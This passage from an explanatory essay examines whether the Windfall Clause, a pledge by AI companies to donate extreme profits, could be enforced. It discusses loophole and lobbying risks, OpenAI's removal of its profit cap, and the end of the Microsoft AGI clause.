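A signed Windfall Clause would probably be a binding contract in the United States, where courts have long been willing to enforce promises to charities. But a company that earned more than 1% of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find loopholes, or bribe and threaten the people who enforce the law. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on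 lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. That assumes a much harsher clause than the one in the table. On the illustrative schedule, the company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, which is still enough to justify spending heavily on lawyers.

The finding that companies would not want to leave the clause during the race gives little assurance that the winner would pay. During the race, the pledge protects each company from a disaster. Once a company has won safely, it has already had that protection and only has to pay what it pledged.

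OpenAI has already dropped one promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company instead. The exchange was not obviously bad for the public, because the non-profit now owns something valuable even if profits stay ordinary. But the non-profit gave up most of its claim to the extremely large profits that were the reason for the cap. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had a term that depended on success, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. That term appeared to end in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

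Such promises are even harder to obtain because companies can make them most easily when they are worth least. Directors of an American company may promise a large donation because it will probably never fall due, so it costs shareholders little. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the same promise might breach the directors' duties if enormous profits were imminent. Handing shares to an independent global trust now would be much harder to reverse, but shareholders would bear the cost immediately.
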